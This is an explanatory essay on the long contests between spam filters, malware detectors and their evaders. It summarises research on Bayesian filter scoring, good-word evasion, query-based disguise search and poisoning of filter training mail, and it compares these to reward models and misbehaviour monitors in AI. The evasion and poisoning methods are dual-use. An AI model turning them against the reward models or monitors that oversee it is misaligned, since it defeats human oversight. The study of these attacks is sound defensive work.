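# Spam filters, malware detectors and CAPTCHAs: what three long contests show about detectors and the systems that evade them

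## How a detector and its evaders adapt to each other

Spam filters, malware detectors and CAPTCHAs are programs that sort what reaches them into wanted and unwanted. For more than two decades, people have studied each of them and changed what they send in order to get through. The defenders respond with a new version, which the evaders then study too. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, called this co-adaptation and thought it unfamiliar to most data-mining researchers, who did not expect anyone to react to the models they deployed.

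AI development now has a similar arrangement. One AI system produces text, code or actions, and a second system scores them or checks them for misbehaviour. Sometimes developers use the scores in training. They train one model, called a reward model, to score another model's outputs, and then train that other model to get high scores. The older contests are useful for comparison because they have a long public record.

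### The three contests

Spam is unsolicited commercial email, usually sent in bulk. A filter at the mail provider or in the recipient's mail program sends each message to the inbox or a spam folder. Spammers want recipients' attention because a few will buy something or hand over their bank details. In 2003, for example, sellers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" advertised mainly through spam, and Fawcett notes that the campaign did well enough for the *New York Times* to write about it.

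Malware is malicious software that gives an attacker the use of someone else's computer or phone, for example to steal passwords or to encrypt the victim's files until someone pays. It arrives as a file, which antivirus software on the device or on a server along the way either allows or blocks. Unlike a spammer, who can reword a message almost at will, a malware author has to keep the program working after every change. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, list this constraint among the differences between malware detection and image or audio recognition.

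A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that people should find easy and programs hard, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Websites use CAPTCHAs to stop bots from doing things like opening free email accounts or buying concert tickets, which a bot could repeat thousands of times. The defender sets the question as well as marking the answer, a freedom that the makers of spam filters and antivirus products do not have.

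### Scores, thresholds and errors

The detector is the program that does the sorting, and Li and colleagues describe how one works for malware. The detector reduces a file to a list of features, which for an Android app might be the permissions it requests and the network addresses in its code. A formula learned from labelled examples turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the file is malicious. The detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, it blocks a file that scores 0.97 and lets one that scores 0.90 run.

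The generator is whoever or whatever produces the inputs, such as a spammer or the software that turns a spammer's message into ten thousand variants.

A false positive is a wanted input that the detector flags, such as a hospital's letter that lands in the spam folder. A false negative is an unwanted input that it lets through. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, includes 6,315 clear false negatives, which are malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

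### Why false alarms limit a detector

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 clean files and 100 malicious ones. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious files and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It raises 99 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

This surprises people because they look at the 99% and forget how rare malicious files are. The mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy, the base rate being the share of all inputs that are unwanted. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of unwanted inputs that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

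share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the false alarms swamp the true ones unless *f* is tiny as well. A better *d* hardly helps, since it cannot go above 1. Moving the threshold on the company's detector might give results like these (the figures are invented):

| Threshold | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
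| Low | 100 of 100 | 10,000 (1%) | 1% |
| Middle | 99 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 9% |
| High | 70 of 100 | 10 (0.001%) | 88% |

The company would like to catch every malicious file, but the low threshold produces another 9,000 false alarms. At the high threshold, the alarms are worth reading, but 30 malicious files get through. An evader therefore only has to beat the detector at a setting its owner can practically use, which may be much more lenient than the strictest one available.

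Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in programs that search computer activity logs for break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. If a detector caught all 20 of those records and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 of the others, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be. The detection rate mattered much less. At the lower false positive rate, if the detector caught only 70% of the intrusion records, 58% of its alarms would still be real. He expected security officers who saw mostly false alarms to soon learn to ignore them all, including the real ones.

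Learned detectors have struggled to reach such rates. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) put most learned intrusion detectors near one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. Accuracy figures can hide the problem. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, tested an Android malware detector on two sets of apps, each with ten clean apps for every malicious one. Accuracy fell from 99.4% on the easier set to 98.0% on the harder one, while the share of malware caught fell from 96% to 85%. Because most of the apps were clean, accuracy mainly reflected how the detector did on those.

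Email is different because spam is common. Fawcett examined one month of one user's mail and found that spam made up between 32% and 90% of each day's messages. Most messages that a decent filter flags will therefore be spam, and the harm of losing legitimate mail limits how strict the filter can be. Fawcett cites the technology chief of the filtering company BrightMail, who argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, since users have to start checking the spam folder again. One early filter therefore flagged a message only if it put the probability of spam above 0.999.

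### What evaders do, and what changes anyway

Evasion means changing an input so that a finished detector misjudges it. When filters began to look for words such as "viagra", spammers put punctuation inside the word, which defeated simple word matching but left the word recognisable to most readers. Poisoning happens earlier and means corrupting the examples the detector learns from. A spammer might fill messages with ordinary business vocabulary, so that a filter trained on them starts to flag ordinary business mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, lists both among the most widely studied attacks on machine learning.

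Evaders do much better if they have feedback access, which is the ability to submit trial inputs and see how the detector judged them. In May 2025 an international police operation seized AVCheck, a service that criminals used to find out whether antivirus tools could detect their malware (CyberScoop, 2025). Dutch police described it as one of the largest services of its kind, according to The Record. A spammer can get much the same feedback by opening an account with a mail provider and sending test messages to that account.

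Drift is change in a detector's inputs over time, which makes a detector trained on old examples less accurate. Some drift has nothing to do with evasion. Fawcett points out that words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak signs of spam until a wave of bank-transfer frauds used them. Terms specific to a playing-card spam campaign lost most of their value for detecting spam when the campaign faded.

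*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how drift affects Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector. It used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malicious, and scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. F1 was 0.85 when the training and test apps were both drawn from all the years mixed together, but 0.47 when Drebin trained only on apps from 2014 and was tested on apps from the next four years. Mixing the years was common in malware research, so many published scores were probably too high. The experiment does not separate deliberate evasion from ordinary change in how people write apps, both of which make a detector less accurate.

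### When the score becomes a target

A detector cannot directly measure what its owner cares about, such as whether the recipient wants a message or whether a program will do harm. It scores inputs using features that correlated with those things in past examples. The score is a proxy that can work well as long as nobody chooses inputs to influence it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

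Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) sorts such failures by cause. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large positive errors. In the extremal form, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the party relying on the proxy, called the regulator, breaks that relationship by intervening. Spam filters and antivirus products usually face the adversarial form, in which another agent with different goals breaks it.

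They divide the adversarial form again, into cobra effects and adversarial misalignment. A cobra effect occurs when the regulator offers a reward for the proxy and people collect it in a way the regulator didn't want. The name comes from a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed them. Adversarial misalignment requires no such reward. The agent knows what the regulator will select for and acts before the regulator does. Spammers and malware authors are examples of adversarial misalignment, since the detector's owner offers them nothing.

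Their model of adversarial misalignment can be explained using email. Let *G* be how much the recipient wants a message, and let the filter's estimate be *M* = *G* + *X*, where *X* is everything else that affects the estimate. The filter delivers messages whose *M* is above a threshold. Let *A* be how well a message serves the spammer's separate goal. The spammer favours messages with a high *A* × *X*, which serve that goal and also have a large error in their favour. If *X* averages zero and is independent of *A*, this product is uncorrelated with *A* across all mail. Among delivered messages the two are positively correlated, because a filter that selects for high *M* also selects for high *X*, and this selection helps the spammer.

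The damage depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error without an adversary. If the errors are normally distributed, the law holds only weakly, meaning that pushing the measure higher improves the goal less and less. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers. Evaders look for extreme errors, so it seems reasonable to fear this reversal wherever they can search freely.

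*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the classification to systems with several agents. Accidental steering and coordination failure can happen without hostile intent. In adversarial optimisation, an opponent uses a model of its victim to find cases the victim handles badly, which is close to evasion. Input spoofing and filtering means feeding the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence, and it covers poisoning. In goal co-option, the opponent takes over the system the victim runs on and does not need to fool the victim. Manheim suggests that simple agents will tend to lose to agents with a more accurate picture of their opponent, which would explain why access to feedback helps an evader so much.

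These categories are loose. The online commentary *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* accepted the adversarial category but found it extremely broad compared with the others. Manheim's own post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* called the 2018 version incomplete and too focused on one agent facing one regulator, whereas a mail provider faces many spammers at once. The categories also give no estimate of how quickly a particular score will decay or whether its owner can repair it in time.

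### Three measures of who is ahead

Researchers mostly report the share of unwanted inputs that a detector catches at a tolerable rate of false positives. The catch rate isn't enough on its own, because a detector that flags everything catches every unwanted input. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard malware classifier that caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. They add that many uses require a rate below 0.1%, where the same classifier would catch fewer.

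Attackers care more about what it costs to get inputs past a detector and how much those inputs earn. The volume of attacks is a poor measure of either. The security firm Kaspersky counted 21.6 million unique malicious files in 2018 and 33.4 million in 2020 (cited by Li and colleagues). The rise could mean that attacks were profitable, or only that making each copy different had become cheaper.

Everyone else cares whether the protected systems stay usable, which means being able to find their email, run their programs and open an account without repeatedly failing a CAPTCHA.

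An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A spammer sends 1 million messages a day to a provider with 100,000 users. Sending costs $10 per million, and each message that reaches an inbox earns a fifth of a cent on average. The filter catches 90%, so 100,000 messages arrive, one per user, and the spammer makes $190 a day. The provider then installs a filter that catches 99% with no more false positives. At the old volume the spammer's profit would drop to $10, so the spammer sends 20 million messages instead. Then 200,000 arrive, two per user, and the profit is $200.

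The provider has made a large advance as measured by the share of spam caught, since the filter now lets through a tenth as many messages per million sent. But the spammer's profit has risen slightly. Users get two spam messages a day instead of one, and their inboxes are about as usable as before. If the price of sending now rises to $25 per million, the spammer loses money at any volume and the campaign stops, even though the filter hasn't changed.

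## Statistical spam filters and the words added to fool them

Programmers who set out to filter spam usually began by writing rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing them. Simple rules did well at first. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. The last few per cent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He then counted the words in mail he had already sorted and used the counts to calculate how likely a new message was to be spam.

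Two papers at a 1998 workshop on text classification, one by Mehran Sahami and colleagues and one by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, had applied statistical learning to junk mail before Graham did. But Graham's essay reached programmers, and by January 2004 such filters were standard, according to *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004).

### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

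The filter starts with two collections of one user's mail, spam and legitimate. Graham had about 4,000 messages in each. It splits every message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include pieces of the headers and formatting code. Suppose a token occurs *b* times in the spam and *g* times in the legitimate mail. Its spam probability *p* is

*p* = *s* / (*s* + *h*), where *s* = *b* / (number of spam messages) and *h* = 2*g* / (number of legitimate messages)

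with *s* and *h* each capped at 1. A word that occurs 30 times in 4,000 spam messages and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate ones has *s* = 0.0075 and *h* = 0.0025, so *p* = 0.75. Without the 2 in the formula, *p* would be 0.86. Graham added the doubling by trial and error to protect legitimate mail. He also kept every *p* between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored very rare words, and gave words the filter had never seen a *p* of 0.4, on the grounds that spam vocabulary is "all too familiar".

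When a message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅))

It treats the message as spam if *P* is above 0.9. The formula is Bayes' rule with the assumptions that spam and legitimate mail are equally likely beforehand and that words are independent pieces of evidence. The second assumption is why the method is called naive Bayes. In practice, words like "dear" and "madam" often appear together, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice. This double counting pushes *P* towards 0 or 1. Graham found so few messages in the middle of the range that the exact threshold hardly mattered.

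On his own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. It also found evidence he would not have thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. Misspelling a word to hide it backfired, because a version with a zero in place of an "o" almost never occurs in legitimate mail and is therefore stronger evidence than the correct spelling. A later version of the filter, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, counted a word separately depending on where it appeared. "Free" scored 0.98 in a subject line and 0.65 in the body, where the original filter had given it 0.76 everywhere.

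### What an added word can do

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. A word with *p* = 0.99 multiplies the odds of spam by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Three such words make the odds 970,299 to 1 (99 × 99 × 99). A word with *p* = 0.01 divides the odds by 99. If the spammer adds one, the odds fall to 9,801 to 1. A second lowers them to 99 to 1, which is still a probability of 0.99. A third makes the odds even, so *P* falls to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.9, and the message reaches the inbox even though it still contains all three spam words.

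Words from a dictionary lower the odds of spam far less. One that the filter has never seen has *p* = 0.4 and multiplies the odds by two-thirds, so three of them leave the odds at 287,496 to 1. The spammer can't make up for this by adding more words, because the filter uses only fifteen tokens. The three incriminating words leave at most twelve places, and filling all twelve with unseen words still leaves the odds at about 7,500 to 1.

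The spammer therefore needs words that are unusually common in the recipient's legitimate mail, and these differ from person to person. For Graham, who designs programming languages, "Lisp" worked almost like a password. One of the few spam messages to get past his filter happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and "Morris", a friend's surname. He pointed out that those words would have been neutral for most people, whose filters would probably have caught the message.

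### Guessing the words, and finding them by trial

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the Bayesian filter POPFile, tested attacks on it with and without feedback for a conference in 2004, and later described the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He first added random words to a short spam message without using feedback, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. For the attack with feedback, he sent 10,000 altered copies to a single user, each containing a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on which copies had arrived, and it identified a small set of words that could get the spam through.

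Contributors to another filter, SpamBayes, discussed the results in a mailing-list thread called *spam classification breaker*. The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and one contributor guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words would not work against anyone else, so the attack required 10,000 messages per victim. A mail program that blocked remote images would have stopped it.

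In the same year, Wittel and Wu tried a better guess at which words would fool a filter in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They took a very short spam message advertising a spyware remover and added between 10 and 400 words to it, either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words. They made 1,000 versions at each length and ran them through two filters, each trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages.

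The first filter, CRM114, blocked every version. It scores sequences of words as well as single words, and random words do not form the phrases found in real email. Adding common words even made most of the messages look slightly more like spam.

SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure, did much worse. With 50 common words added, it marked 984 of the 1,000 versions as unsure and the other 16 as spam. With 100, it accepted 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it accepted them all. Dictionary words were less effective, but adding 400 of them still got 858 versions accepted. Training SpamBayes on the original message helped only a little, as 735 of the versions with 100 common words still got through.

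These results seem to conflict with Graham-Cumming's 0.04%. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filters' training mail or scoring methods might explain the difference. The test message may also have been unusually easy to disguise. It contained only a few words for the added ones to outweigh, and critics objected that it had minimal headers, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily. A single message also cannot show how often the attack would work on spam in general.

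### Good words against a shared filter

Large mail providers often train one filter for everyone, so a word list that works on one account works on all of them. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how vulnerable such a filter is. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter (also known as logistic regression) on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested both on 10,000 later messages sent to other users.

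Naive Bayes and maximum-entropy filters both add up the weights of a message's features and compare the total with a threshold. In naive Bayes, a word's weight is the logarithm of the factor by which the word multiplies the odds that the message is spam, and the filter calculates it from that word's own counts. The maximum-entropy filter sets all its weights together to best separate the labelled examples. When each filter's threshold was set to flag 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. The 10% is partly an artefact, because users had mislabelled some of the mail.

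The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, but it gave some words very large weights. The word it most strongly associated with legitimate mail could alone cancel 63% of the margin by which it blocked a typical spam message, compared with at most 13% for any word in naive Bayes.

When an attacker had no feedback from the filter, adding random dictionary words made spam easier to catch, because so many spammers already did this that the words had become signs of spam. Common English words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand of them. The best choices were words that are frequent in ordinary writing and rare in spam, which anyone could find by comparing public collections of text. About 150 of these words or fewer got half of the blocked spam past either filter, but only if the attacker chose the right collection for that filter. Words from Reuters news articles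 were the best choice against naive Bayes, where it took 112, and the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735.

An attacker who can see which test messages get through first finds a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding a single word to that message shows whether the word is useful, because a useful word gets the message into the inbox. A longer search finds the strongest of the useful words. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, and the average number of test messages needed to find those words.

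| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best public word list, no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| Any useful words found by testing | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Strongest words found by testing | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

Spammers who could test messages against the filter needed only about a quarter as many added words to fool naive Bayes, and a sixteenth as many to fool maximum entropy. Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on how many people the filter protects. Lowd and Meek reckoned that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails through, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting 1,000 accounts. This favours small and personal filters, as Graham had argued.

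They also looked for defences. Adding noise to the filter's answers would mostly force the attacker to send more tests, and would introduce new errors. Training the maximum-entropy filter to prefer smaller weights forced attackers to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Reducing the weights further would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

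Retraining was the only defence they found effective. They added words to each spam message in half of their test set until it got through or had 100 added words, then retrained the filters on the results. This is an early case of adversarial training, which means retraining a detector on inputs made to fool it. Before retraining, the attacks made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the word list, and made maximum entropy block over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much of the remaining test spam as they had before any attack, to within 1.4%, whether or not it contained added words.

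The recovery is impressive, but the attacker in the experiment could not search for new words against the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists of words. The assumption seems plausible for a large provider's filter, since users report spam all day and finding a new list takes thousands of test messages, but it would fail for a filter that its owner updates twice a year.

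### The contest as a game

Retraining responds to an attack that has already happened. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, asked whether a filter could allow for the attack in advance. They described filtering as a game in which each side weighs costs. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message delivered, and pays for each change to it. If *x* is the original message and *A*(*x*) the altered one, the spammer's payoff is

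(value if *A*(*x*) gets through) − (cost of changing *x* into *A*(*x*))

In the main experiments, the spammer gained 20 units for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added. The filter's owner gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message flagged.

Against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, the spammer's best move is the cheapest set of changes that brings the message below the threshold. If that costs more than 20, the spammer leaves the message alone. The filter's owner can make the same calculation. For each incoming message *x*′, the improved filter works out

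*P*(*x*′ | spam) = the sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over every original *x* that the spammer would turn into *x*′

Even if a message looks innocent, the improved filter treats it as more likely to be spam when it is exactly what a spammer would produce by altering a common kind of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before any attack and all 481 once the spammer could add words. The improved filter missed 93 when words were added. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164. The improved filter also flagged fewer legitimate messages, partly because it assumed that most spam would be disguised, and so treated an undisguised message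 that looked a little like spam as more likely to be legitimate.

The success depends on strong assumptions. Each side is assumed to know the other's costs, and the spammer is assumed to know the filter exactly, play perfectly and not realise that the filter has been adjusted. The original training mail is assumed to be free of tampering (see the next section). Lowd and Meek called the assumptions about the spammer unrealistic. A careless spammer might do better than a perfect one by sending undisguised spam that the filter was not adjusted to catch.

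When Dalvi and colleagues had the spammers and the filter take turns repeatedly, their strategies never settled. Spammers added words that looked innocent to the filter, and after retraining those words no longer did. The spammers then dropped them, so the words looked innocent again in the next round. The filter's payoff alternated between two values but stayed well above that of plain naive Bayes in every round.

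### How little an evader needs to know

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, replaced the all-knowing spammer with one who can only send test messages and see whether they get through. They asked how many tests this spammer needs to find a version that gets past the filter and changes few words of the message the spammer would ideally send.

Their theorem covers any linear filter, meaning one that adds up feature weights and applies a threshold, provided each feature is either present or absent and every change counts equally. A spammer who starts with one blocked and one delivered message can always find a version of the blocked message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests needed grows only as a fixed power of the number of features, whereas trying every combination would take exponentially many.

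The method starts from the delivered message, which may be very different from the ideal spam, and counts every difference between them as a change. It undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces two changes with one wherever the message still gets through. When it stops, the message has at most twice as many changes as the smallest disguise that works. To see why, suppose there were a disguise with fewer than half as many changes. Together, those changes would do at least as much to get the message past the filter, so the strongest of them would have more effect than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. The method could then have replaced those two with the stronger one, so it would not have stopped.

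A spammer can find a near-optimal disguise without understanding how the filter works, which is a much harder problem. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect how the filter classifies a message is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

They tried the method 1,000 times on each of the two Hotmail filters. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the typical disguise took 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. But finding a disguise typically took 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the search to 1,000 common words reduced these numbers to 25,000 and 10,000, though the disguises then needed a few more changes. In 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the maximum-entropy runs,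 the method could not start because no change to the words in the body would reverse the filter's verdict.

The theorem assumes that the filter doesn't change, returns its real verdict on every test message and never blocks the account sending the tests. It also assumes that the spammer can guess which features matter. Lowd and Meek left open whether what a spammer learns from today's filter would help against a later one, which is probably the more important question for email.

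### What spammers did in practice

Few spammers seem to have gone to such lengths. Wittel and Wu observed that most real attacks targeted the way a filter splits a message into words, rather than its statistics. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) examined 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos had collected between July 2003 and April 2004, and found that about 80% used some trick. Spammers broke up words typical of spam with hidden formatting code, or added innocent-looking sentences in white text on a white background, which the filter would read but the recipient would not see. A more elaborate trick cut the text into vertical strips and laid them side by side in a table, so that the filter read only fragments of the sentences people saw.

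Spammers were also putting more work into each message. Conference notes published by Apache (2004), the foundation behind the SpamAssassin filter, summarise Geoff Hulten's Microsoft study of Hotmail spam. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 in 2003 to 1.73 in 2004, when up to 20% of spam contained disguised words. Links to respectable websites, added to make a message look innocent, were absent in 2003 but appeared in 10% of spam in 2004.

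At the same time, the share of messages in Graham-Cumming's collection that used no tricks was growing. He thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. For example, white text on a white background hides words from the reader, but genuine messages rarely use it, so its presence suggests spam.

To look directly for the effect of filters on spam, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran the content rules from six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. After almost every release, the rules it introduced matched less and less of the incoming spam. Subject lines all in capitals fell from 13% of spam to 1% after SpamAssassin began to look for them, and a type of badly forged message identifier fell from 23% to 1%. But illegal characters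 in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% after SpamAssassin began to detect them.

The timing suggests that SpamAssassin may have caused the changes, but does not prove it. Disguising words with formatting code had begun to decline by the end of 2003, before the SpamAssassin rules against it came out in June 2004. Other filters may have been responsible, or spammers may have moved to new software.

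Old tricks survived alongside new ones. In 2010 the newest rules were the best match for about 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues concluded that filters face many spammers at different stages, and warned that a filter designed for a single evolving opponent might start letting old spam through. This is a problem for the game described by Dalvi and colleagues, which has only one spammer.

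The share of tricks that died out is less certain. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, used 169,274 spam messages to repeat a 2006 study by Calton Pu and Steve Webb. They classed 51% of the features that SpamAssassin tests for as extinct, close to the 48% in the original study. However, their definition included features that had never been common in their collection, so the true share was probably lower. The studies differed more on how many features persisted, with 31% in the newer one and 13% in the older.

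### Text that the filter cannot read

The surest way for a spammer to beat a filter that checks words is to put the whole advertisement in a picture, which people read as easily as text. Samosseiko and Thomas (2006) called 2006 the era of image spam, and pointed out that pictures were invisible to most filters and that spammers could vary them endlessly. Kaspersky also identified graphical techniques as that year's distinguishing feature.

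It is hard to say how much spam used images. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, examined an archive of 5.1 million messages and found image attachments in less than 5% of them in every year. But the archive came from one person's trap addresses, which may have missed the main campaigns. Images did not replace text. By the first half of 2013, more than 80% of the spam in the archive was a single block of text with no attachments or alternative versions.

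### Who was ahead on text

By 2004 the defenders were ahead on text, judged by the share of spam caught. Graham's filter missed fewer than 1 in 200 spam messages without losing any legitimate mail, and Yerazunis put the limit for most Bayesian filters at about 99.9% accuracy. Spammers could easily add words, but they had trouble guessing which ones would get past a filter trained on one person's mail, and any list they used widely would soon be in the training data.

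Defenders had to keep retraining their filters to stay ahead. A spammer with a test account could make a shared filter nearly useless if nobody retrained it. Defenders also benefited from the limits of spammers' software. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham noted that it could insert random words or misspell existing ones, but could not rewrite a sales pitch in less suspicious language. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. Language models can now rewrite each message separately.

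Even if a spammer rewrites a message perfectly, a filter can still use its links and headers. Graham had predicted that filtering would reduce spam to a friendly line and a link, leaving the filter to judge it mainly by the link. The headers would still show the route the message had taken. Malayter (2003), a SpamBayes contributor, reported in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters* that links and headers already exposed most messages padded with random words. These are harder for a spammer to change than wording because they depend on which servers and web addresses the spammer controls.

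## Corrupting the mail a spam filter learns from

Regular retraining was the best defence against added words, but it also lets spammers write some of the filter's training examples. Anyone who knows an email address can send mail to it, and a filter that retrains on everything that arrives will learn from the spammer's messages too. Sorting the training mail by hand does not keep these messages out, because the user will correctly label them as spam and the filter will still train on them. In their 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume that attackers can add training examples in this way, and they call this the contamination assumption.

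An attacker can use the same words for evasion, hoping that the filter will deliver the message, or for poisoning, hoping that the filter will learn from it as spam.

### How ordinary words become evidence of spam

Suppose a filter like Graham's has learned from 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. The word "quarterly" appears in 10 of the legitimate messages and 1 of the spam, so its presence in a message divides the odds that the message is spam by 20. An attacker then sends 80 spam messages containing the word, about 1% of the training mail. After retraining, 81 of the 4,080 spam messages contain "quarterly", and the word now multiplies the odds of spam by about 4. As a result, a legitimate email about quarterly results looks more like spam to the filter.

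Very common words are harder to poison. If "meeting" appears in 400 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, it divides the odds that a message is spam by 40 before the attack and still divides them by about 8 afterwards. But most words in anyone's mail are rare, and one attack message can contain thousands of them.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried this on the same mailing-list collection that Dalvi and colleagues used. To every spam message they added 102 words chosen at random from the 1,000 most common words in English. Before the attack, 84.7% of the messages their naive Bayes filter flagged were spam. Afterwards only 67.1% were, which implies that the filter flagged roughly 240 of the 2,412 legitimate messages instead of about 90. For a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words, the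 share fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

The attack also hurt the spammer, because adding the words raised the share of spam the filter caught from 99.6% to 100%.

### Making a filter useless with 1% of its mail

Stern and colleagues had poisoned every spam message in their collection. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker could do more damage with far fewer messages. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that trains one SpamBayes filter on everyone's mail and retrains it regularly, perhaps every week. They assumed that the attacker can write anything in the body of a message but cannot choose the headers, and that the organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam.

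The best attack message against SpamBayes would contain every word that might appear in legitimate email, because adding a word to the message does not change the score of any other word and can only raise the expected spam score of later mail. The dictionary attack approximates this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another version uses the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, because people's email contains slang and misspellings that dictionaries leave out.

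The experiment used mail from a public collection that combines email from the energy company Enron with spam. With about 10,000 messages in the training set, 101 attack messages were enough to make SpamBayes unusable. The Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues considered marking a legitimate message as unsure nearly as bad as marking it as spam, because users have to sort through unsure mail themselves. The attack had little effect on how the filter classified spam.

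The 1% is a share of messages, so it understates how much text the attacker sent. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original training mail. Each attack message was about as long as 300 ordinary emails.

The focused attack needs much less text because it aims to block one expected message. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids sends the customer spam containing the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. After learning from this spam, the filter may send a rival's bid to the spam folder.

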